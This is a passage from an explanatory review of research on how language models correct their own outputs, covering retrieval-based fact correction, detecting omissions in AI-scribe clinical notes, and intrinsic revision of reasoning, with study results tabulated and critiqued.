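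Retrieval-based correctors can also make unnecessary edits. In *CLFEC* (2026), one running on DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in error-free Chinese text, while text with factual errors needed only 0.33. A version in which the model worked as an agent made 0.39 in error-free text, which is better but still too many.

### Checking without the draft in view

A search can also return a source that repeats the draft's mistake. One claim Gao and colleagues tested was that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the claim itself returned an article that repeated it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina.

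Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, studied a similar problem in models that describe images, audio and video. A model that looks at a picture with a faulty caption beside it may see what the caption describes. They therefore had the model list facts from the input before it had written anything, and list the caption's claims separately. A program gave each claim a risk score:

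risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict

Support measures how well the claim matches the closest fact from the input, with some credit from related claims. Conflict measures how strongly the input facts contradict the claim, and λ sets how much conflict counts. The model then revised the riskiest claims.

The table shows the effect of each step on image captions by a 7-billion-parameter model. The first score measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture, so lower is better. The second measures similarity to human captions, so higher is better.

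| Method | False objects | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.070 | 0.588 |
| Feedback written with the caption in view | 0.080 | 0.528 |
| Facts listed separately | 0.070 | 0.603 |
| Facts listed separately and ranked by risk | 0.050 | 0.643 |

The title's claim that self-correction can amplify hallucinations rests on a small difference here. False objects rose by 0.010, while the score for unrevised captions varied by 0.008 between runs. The fall in similarity is larger and is better evidence that the feedback did harm. With GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the complete method reduced false objects by 38–67% compared with no revision.

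### Accuracy and informativeness

In the invented example, the corrector flagged five claims, three false and two true. If it had deleted all five, the answer would have kept 14 true claims and one false one, for a precision of 93.3%, compared with 84.2% from correcting them. But the reader would have had two fewer true claims and no corrections of the false ones.

SERC's table shows the same effect with real answers. Chain-of-Verification with retrieval raised precision by 13 points but left fewer supported claims than the original answers had. SERC had higher precision than RARR, but its answers contained about 2.5 fewer supported claims on average.

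EFEC, an older editor than RARR, often reduced a whole passage to one sentence. In Gao and colleagues' tests on factual questions, EFEC raised the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported from 35.4% to 48.3%, while RARR reached only 43.4%. But EFEC scored 10.4 out of 100 for preserving the original text, compared with 83.1 for RARR.

Measuring recall as well discourages deletion. *FactCorrector* measures recall as min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the median number of claims in an answer. Deleting true claims lowers this score only if *S* falls below *K*, so a long answer can lose some true claims without penalty.

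Making a claim less specific is often better than deleting it. If the evidence confirms that a treaty dates from the 1840s but not that it dates from 1846, the corrector can keep the decade. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tested this on 11,705 claims, 92.3% of which the evidence supported. Withholding whole answers kept only 62.9% of the detail. Making doubtful claims less specific kept 93.8% of it and raised precision to 98.7%. Deleting the doubtful claims gave almost the same precision, 98.8%, but a lower score on a combined measure of accuracy and usefulness (0.902 compared with 0.913).

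A corrector can also avoid damage by making very few edits. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) had two models compare each claim with the source article, Wikipedia and web results. The system left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged, but it raised the average factual score of the 57 inaccurate ones only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When a different model managed the process, the system made no edits.

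Once the evidence is available, writing a new answer may be better than editing the draft. *Return or Revise?* (2026) found that, in question answering, choosing between the draft and a new answer based on retrieved documents worked better than choosing between the draft and a revision. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain.

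## Omitted information in clinical notes

A corrector that checks an answer claim by claim can find a false statement, but an omission leaves no claim to check. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, can leave out an allergy or an examination result, and the rest of the note will still read naturally. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

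The study tests the usual safeguard, an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note and reports problems. Because the judge has the transcript, it has all the information it needs to find an omission.

### Why a gap is hard to find

Models also have difficulty finding omitted text outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A simple program can solve this task, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of only 71.2 out of 100.

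Extra lines were much easier to find than missing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5 at finding lines inserted into poems, but 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 at finding lines removed from them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of its input. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to one that has been removed. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average scores of the three models rose from 66.9 to 83.3, from 35.5 to 52.1 and from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. Nor are the markers a practical remedy, since a corrector would have to find the omissions before it could mark them.

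These models date from early 2025, so their scores can't be used to judge current models. The task is also simpler than checking a clinical note, because a note rewords what people said and rightly leaves much of it out.

### Building notes with a known omission

Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. Doctors' own notes could not serve as the answer key. The researchers took 98 of them from two public collections of mock consultations and had a model compare each with its transcript. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. The audit was strict, and the first collection's notes are brief by design, but many of the discrepancies were serious.

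They therefore built the answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls check the list. In a test on consultations the researchers had written themselves, this recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed.
2. A model repairs the doctor's note using the transcript and the list. The result is the clean note.
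3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a chosen fact.
4. A program deletes the fact, either everywhere or only from its main place, and a model tidies the grammar if necessary.
5. Models from two different families check that the deletion worked, that no other fact has gone and that the note still reads naturally.

The last check rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, often because a mention of it remained. Of the 1,791 facts in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place.

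The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. The main test excludes five omission pairs from consultations that the researchers had used to develop prompts. In the other 293, the omitted fact is completely missing from the note in 150, partly present in 86, and still stated in full elsewhere in the note in 57. Two models also graded how important each fact was. For example, a drug allergy is critical, while a patient's occupation is usually only supporting information.

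The pairs with added or altered content all come from an earlier version of the set, which could distort the comparison with omissions. But when the researchers used only the new omission pairs, the difference between the two kinds of error grew slightly.

### Comparing twins and flagging single notes

One way to test a judge is to have it score both notes in a pair. It gets a full point if it gives the flawed note the lower score and half a point for a tie:

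paired score = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A judge that gives every note the same score gets a paired score of 0.5, the same as guessing. One judge ordered 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in 63%, for a paired score of 0.585.

A clinic has only one version of each note, so it needs a judge that can flag a flawed note without comparing it to another version. The test for this measures how often the judge flags notes with omissions and how often it flags notes without them.

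Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, all using the same GPT model without reasoning. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), while others also checked whether the note left out anything important (completeness). Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each judge either once or eight times, combining the answers from the eight runs.

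| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
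| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, and none was usable on single notes. The two that flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about 32% of the clean ones, so they were almost as unselective as GPT-5.2 was with the Sinhala translations.

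A Gemini judge showed the same contrast, with paired scores of 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. But it did better on single notes, where one version flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. The failure on single notes therefore depends partly on the model.

The researchers also ran the best of the eight judges on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. Each text contains at most one wrong statement, and there is no transcript to check it against. The researchers measured how well the judge's scores separated flawed texts from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance. The judge reached 0.811 on MEDEC but 0.575 on the omissions, even though it had a transcript to check against when looking for omissions.

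### Changes that barely helped

Checking completeness helped a little, as did using a score and asking eight times. Together, the three changes raised the paired score on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634.

The researchers also edited the prompt of a judge from their own company's product. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" did not help. With the line deleted, the judge flagged 13.1% of flawed notes and had a paired score of 0.505. Replacing the line with an instruction to report omissions raised these figures to 25.6% and 0.556. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with every version of the prompt, which is above the 10% maximum the researchers consider usable.

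Finally, they used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt, analyses the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. The best new prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 points above the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points below it on 47 new ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The judge could not reason before answering during the search, which turned out to matter.

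### Checking for presence instead of absence

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues had more success when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one.

They did this in two ways. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
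2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A model decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact out of about 38 makes little difference. On the 47 consultations kept for testing, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

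The other method is a single call to a judge model, with instructions to list the facts and check each one. GEPA wrote this prompt in an early run. Without reasoning, the judge flagged notes with omissions about as often as clean notes (23.0% and 21.9%). With a reasoning budget, it gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could treat any lower score as a flag.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
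|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired score, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact, its importance and a quote from the transcript | A score below 10 |

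If 20 of every 100 notes had an omission, both the pipeline and the single call would miss most of the omissions. The pipeline would flag about five of the 20 notes and about two clean ones, and the single call would flag about seven of the 20 and about five clean ones.

The single call detects more, but the pipeline is more useful to a rewriter because it identifies the missing fact. The pipeline is bad at finding added or altered content, since an invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the list. A system that used the pipeline would also need to check the claims in the note.

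The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. The pipeline's rule held up on the omissions not used to choose it, catching 27.8% of them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the single call caught 34.4% of omissions and flagged 6.4% of clean notes.

### The effect of reasoning

The pipeline uses more computation than a single judge, which might explain its advantage. Fox and colleagues tested this by giving several single-call judges a large reasoning budget. The table shows paired scores on the 131 omissions from the 47 test consultations. The last row shows a simpler pipeline without the grading step.

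| Judge | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt written by GEPA | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Pipeline, with a verdict on each fact | 0.786 | – |

Reasoning closed about half of the gap between the basic judge and the pipeline. It helped the GEPA prompt most, because that prompt describes a procedure that takes space to carry out, and it made almost no difference to the hand-written prompt. Reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so omissions remained harder to detect.

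Giving the basic judge the list of facts closed about a third of the gap between it and the pipeline. The rest seems to come from the pipeline making a separate decision about each fact. Even with the list, a judge that had to give one overall score used only four values for 198 notes.

The pipeline and the method used to build the test both begin by listing facts from the transcript, which could inflate the pipeline's score. However, a much cruder fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, had a similar paired score (0.801), so the result is unlikely to depend on particular prompts. No independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are faults in the notes, so the test may still favour methods that treat the transcript as a checklist.

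### Facts stated elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when the missing fact still appears elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section no longer records a finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single call flagged four (7.0%), about the same rate as for clean notes.

Fox and colleagues count these notes as missing information because in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining mention is under a different heading, where someone looking for the fact might not see it. But in 37 of the 61 it is in the assessment and plan, so a doctor who reads the whole note can still find it. These are the least serious omissions in the set, and arguably a problem of organisation rather than missing information. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. A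 rewriter could make the repair without the transcript, because the fact is already in the note.

### Real notes and human reviewers

The planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones. Fox and colleagues also tested the methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier audit had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the others.

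The false-alarm rates are much higher than in the main test because real notes leave out more facts, and some of the 174 notes may contain omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single call, it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. The best of the eight original judges caught 29.9% and flagged 9.8%, so the improvement was mostly a reduction in false alarms. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the right fact in 34 of 45 cases, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

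The study has no human baseline. It cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. This suggests that people also miss many omissions, but that omissions are not much harder for them to catch than other errors. However, the task was different, and detection rates in other human studies reach 92%.

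A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but is one of the paper's authors.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and the team designed the pipeline. They disclose this in the paper and have released the 500 pairs, the judges' verdicts on them and the prompts. They also report that the much cheaper single call detects more omissions than the pipeline.

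### Learning what a summary should include

A consultation transcript is short enough for a model to list its facts. A hospital record can contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary, so a corrector also has to judge which facts are important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this judgment using summaries that doctors had written.

The training data came from 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences in the source notes. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence according to whether the doctor's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict these labels. For a new admission, the smaller model selects the 100 sentences it predicts a doctor would be most likely to include. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and any sentence the summary doesn't cover becomes a candidate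 omission.

Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. They also reviewed ten from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, without knowing which system had produced each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Candidates confirmed by both doctors | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
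| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one doctor | 5.64 | 3.32 |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but the doctors disagreed about many of the candidates. They also saw a language model's explanation with each one, which may have influenced them. The study doesn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required the doctors to read about 580 sentences per admission.

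Doctors' past summaries are also an imperfect guide, because doctors leave things out too. A model that learns from them may treat a commonly omitted fact as unimportant.

### Restoring a missing fact from the source

Once a detector has named the missing fact and found it in the source, the repair is fairly simple. Here is an invented example. A patient tells her doctor that she has had pain under her ribs for two days, that clindamycin once gave her a rash, and that she teaches at a primary school. The scribe writes:

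> Two days of pain under the right ribs. Tender on examination. Plan: blood tests and ultrasound.

A checker that listed the facts might produce this table:

| Fact from the transcript | In the note? | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Pain for two days | Present | Critical |
| Clindamycin caused a rash | Absent | Critical |
| Works as a teacher | Absent | Peripheral |

The rewriter adds one line and leaves the rest alone:

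> Two days of pain under the right ribs. Tender on examination. **Allergies: clindamycin (rash).** Plan: blood tests and ultrasound.

A corrector that saw only the note might notice that it had no allergy section, but it couldn't know what to write there, and "no known allergies" would be a dangerous guess. The source supplies the missing fact, and the importance grade helps keep out unimportant details, such as the patient's job.

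A false alarm usually does less damage here than in factual correction. If the rewriter adds a fact that the note already contains or doesn't need, the note gets longer but stays true, as long as the fact was extracted correctly.

Fox and colleagues did something similar when they prepared the clean notes. A model listed every discrepancy between a doctor's note and the transcript, and more than half were missing facts. It then fixed the material discrepancies with as few edits as possible. After the first round, 37 of the 98 notes passed a strict check. Another 44 passed after a second round, and 17 never passed. Notes needed an average of 16 to 19 edits, depending on the collection, which is a much larger repair than adding one allergy. The researchers don't report how often an edit damaged something that was already right.

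Lin and colleagues suggest sending the omissions that OmitEHR finds back to the model that wrote the summary, but they haven't tested this. There is good evidence about how well models detect omissions in clinical notes, but little about how well a detector and rewriter together would repair them.

### Questions without a source

When a user asks an open question, usually no document lists what the answer should contain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They showed models a definition and a list of words that were supposed to match it, then asked them to remove wrong words and add missing ones. Some lists were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed.

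| Reviewing model | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unneeded words added per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words mainly by adding many more words overall. GPT-5.1 did the same, suggesting additions for 84.2% of the complete lists but identifying the omission in only 56.9% of the incomplete ones. The answer key came from a dictionary that lacks some synonyms, so a few of the words counted as unneeded may have been correct.

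To rule this out, Chen and colleagues ran a version whose prompt contained 15 candidate words and an exact rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 caught 63.6% of the omissions but also made additions to 54.4% of the complete lists, and the difference was not statistically significant. Having a source was not enough if the model didn't check it item by item. In a related task where GPT-5.1 had to select all the words that fit the rule, its F1 score was 67.3 without reasoning and 97.6 with it, probably because reasoning let it test each word in turn.

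Without a list of candidates, a reviewer can't be certain that an answer is complete. Suppose a list of words meaning "large" contains "big", "huge" and "tiny". A reviewer can test each word and reject "tiny", but to discover that "enormous" is missing, it has to think of the word first. Even if it tests a hundred other words and rejects them all, the next one might belong. This applies to both people and models, unless they know how many words there should be or can test every possible one.

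A model can try to make its own checklist by answering several times and combining the answers. Chen and colleagues had models write each list ten times, then judge every word in any of them. The ten attempts together contained at most 55% of the correct words, and the filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt. A model may leave the same fact out of both its answer and its checklist.

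Someone who knows the subject can write the checklist instead. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) paired each of 157 practical questions with a list of points that a good answer needed, written before any model had answered. Reviewers checked the lists, which contained 743 points, 348 of them critical. GPT-6.1 Sol and two small open models almost never left out a critical point completely, in either English or Bengali. More often, they got the point wrong or said too little about it.

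One question asked what to do when files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. Qwen3.5-9B's Bengali answer omitted the advice to disconnect the computer from the network. It also recommended restoring the system to an earlier date, which could destroy evidence that the user should preserve. A corrector that looked only for missing topics would have caught only the first problem. The low omission rate covers only the points on Roy's lists, so leaving out anything else would not have counted.

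## Flawed reasoning revised without outside feedback

A wrong sum in a mathematics solution should be easier to find than a missing allergy in a clinical note. The question determines the answer, so a corrector needs only sound reasoning, not a transcript or search results. Several papers from 2023 reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains had depended on access to the correct answers.

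Each model answered a question, commented on any problems in its answer, and then answered again with those comments in view. In the earlier experiments, researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as one was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this rule. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

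| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, using the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the key, the harm rate is zero by design, because the model retries every wrong answer and no right ones. Even blind guessing would then raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Without the key, accuracy fell in all four rows.

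The wording of the review prompt explains some of the fall in accuracy. One prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. With a milder prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K dropped only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. But none of the prompts raised accuracy.

An unclear first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%.

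### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and keeping track of swapped objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions, and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first wrong step, but it was right only 52.9% of the time, including when it correctly reported that there was no mistake.

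For the repair test, the researchers cut each solution off just before the wrong step. PaLM 2 wrote a different step and finished the solution. For comparison, the researchers also restarted solutions from random places.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
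| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, fixing 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as a random restart. But the paper's title overstates the result, because most wrong answers stayed wrong in every puzzle. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. For most puzzles, these losses were measured on 45 or fewer solutions.

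Tyen and colleagues found that a simulated error locator had to be right about 60–70% of the time on most puzzles before the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers made wrong. They calculate that even with perfect error locations, revision would lower a generator's accuracy on object tracking from 99% to 92.8%.

### People and models revising the same answers

These are old models, and neither study shows how well people would do. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five newer models the same questions, then showed them an earlier answer and let them keep or change it. There were three tasks:

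- rating 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, where the right answer is the reviewer's own rating;
- choosing which of four lines of reasoning leads to a given answer to a mathematics question, even if that answer is wrong (709 questions);
- answering 250 questions about the timing of events.

The table shows results before and after revision. The results for the ratings are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The other results are accuracies.

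| Reviser | Film ratings | Mathematics | Timing of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

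People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. People also started lower on two of them, and their revised ratings were only about as accurate as the weakest model's first ratings. The accuracy of the majority vote among people rose more, from 90.3% to 97.6% in mathematics. But the second round had about twice as many answers per question, including revisions of other people's answers, so some of that rise probably came from having more votes.

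As a control, Tao and colleagues also had each model answer the questions ten times without seeing its first answer. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, revision was significantly worse than a fresh attempt in six, not significantly different in eight, and significantly better in one, Claude on the timing of events (54.8% with revision, 53.0% with a fresh attempt). Tao and colleagues write that no such gain occurred, but their table shows it. The study had no equivalent control for people, so it is unclear whether they benefited from seeing the earlier answer or just from a second try.

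The instructions may have lowered the models' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

Two later models also failed to improve in mathematics. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

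### Telling a model only that it is wrong

The models did show some ability to detect their errors. In mathematics, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

Even a good ratio may not raise accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, then changes 4 of its right answers and 5 of its wrong ones. It has changed wrong answers at five times the rate of right ones (25% compared with 5%). All 4 of the changed right answers become wrong, but if the model guesses among the three remaining options, an average of only 1.7 of the 5 changed wrong answers become right. So accuracy falls by about 2 points.

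Tao and colleagues then did the error detection for each model by telling it whether its answer to the mathematics question was right or wrong, without revealing the right option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the rest would recover 33.3% of its wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong first answers (approx.) | Recovery rate | Gain over revision without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
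| Llama 3.1 405B | 159 | 16.8% | 5.9 points |
| Mistral Large | 177 | 17.1% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 33.4% | 7.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 121 | 37.2% | 6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 41.3% | 1.1 points |

Llama and Mistral would have done much better by picking another option at random. Tao and colleagues suggest that one signal is often too weak to override a confident wrong answer. A model may also reject its first choice and then pick another plausible wrong answer.

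The paper concludes that the strongest models can genuinely correct themselves, but their margins over guessing are too small to establish this. DeepSeek-R1 beat guessing by about three questions and Claude by about five. Averaging over ten runs reduces the noise between runs but does not show that the result would hold for other questions.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from keeping correct answers. Once the models had confirmation that an answer was correct, they kept it 97% to 99.9% of the time.

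### Is revision just generating again?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. Call the question *X*, the right answer *Y* and the model's first answer *A*. The model produces *A* from *X* plus some random choices. For someone who already has *X*, then, *A* contains no further information about *Y*:

H(*Y* | *X*, *A*) = H(*Y* | *X*)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer. Seeing the first answer, *A*, does not reduce H, so a revised answer is another sample from the same model, influenced by the first. A source, a test result or a hint from the answer key can reduce H because it comes from outside the model.

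The paper defines information gain as the right answer's log probability after revision minus its log probability before. As the paper acknowledges, this restates the change in accuracy on another scale, so it provides no separate support for the argument.

The argument is less convincing for mathematics than for film ratings. A review does not determine the number its author chose, so a reader who has only the review and a first guess lacks information. In mathematics the question determines the answer, so H(*Y* | *X*) is already zero. The model instead lacks computation, and a second pass supplies more of it.

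A proposed answer can also make the remaining work easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication. A reasoner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the suggestion, but a language model might gain a lot because its computation is limited.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tests this with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each lists conditions such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₂ is false", and the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

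The next table compares SAT with 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The recovery and harm rates come from the study's counts of changed answers.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery / harm | HLE accuracy | HLE recovery / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
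| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and made very few right ones wrong. This is strong evidence that revision can do more than produce another random attempt.

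Accuracy also rose on HLE, but only because Claude Haiku had so few right answers to lose. It started with 22, lost 17 of them, and got 22 others right, which looks much more like answering the questions again than like correcting mistakes.

The SAT result has a weakness that Huang and colleagues warned about. The review prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one, while the first prompt asked only for a solution that met them all. The study also didn't compare the revised solutions with fresh attempts. A short program can check a SAT solution perfectly, so a model's own check matters more for problems that no program can check.

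The same pattern is weaker on less artificial tasks. Across 23 reasoning tasks, revision helped more when the answers were easier to check, as rated by two language models (a correlation of 0.65). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

### Revision compared with more attempts

Any benefit from revision may come from the extra computation, which could also be used to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues compared voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised one another's answers to GSM8K questions. With nine answers per question, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting reached 88.2%. Voting also did better in Mirzaei's comparison, which used equal numbers of tokens.

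*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) reports the opposite. Its method generates eight solutions, revises each four times, and takes the most common final answer. In each revision, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. The table compares this method with a vote over eight unrevised solutions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

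| Model | Vote, no revision | Vote after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 56.2% |
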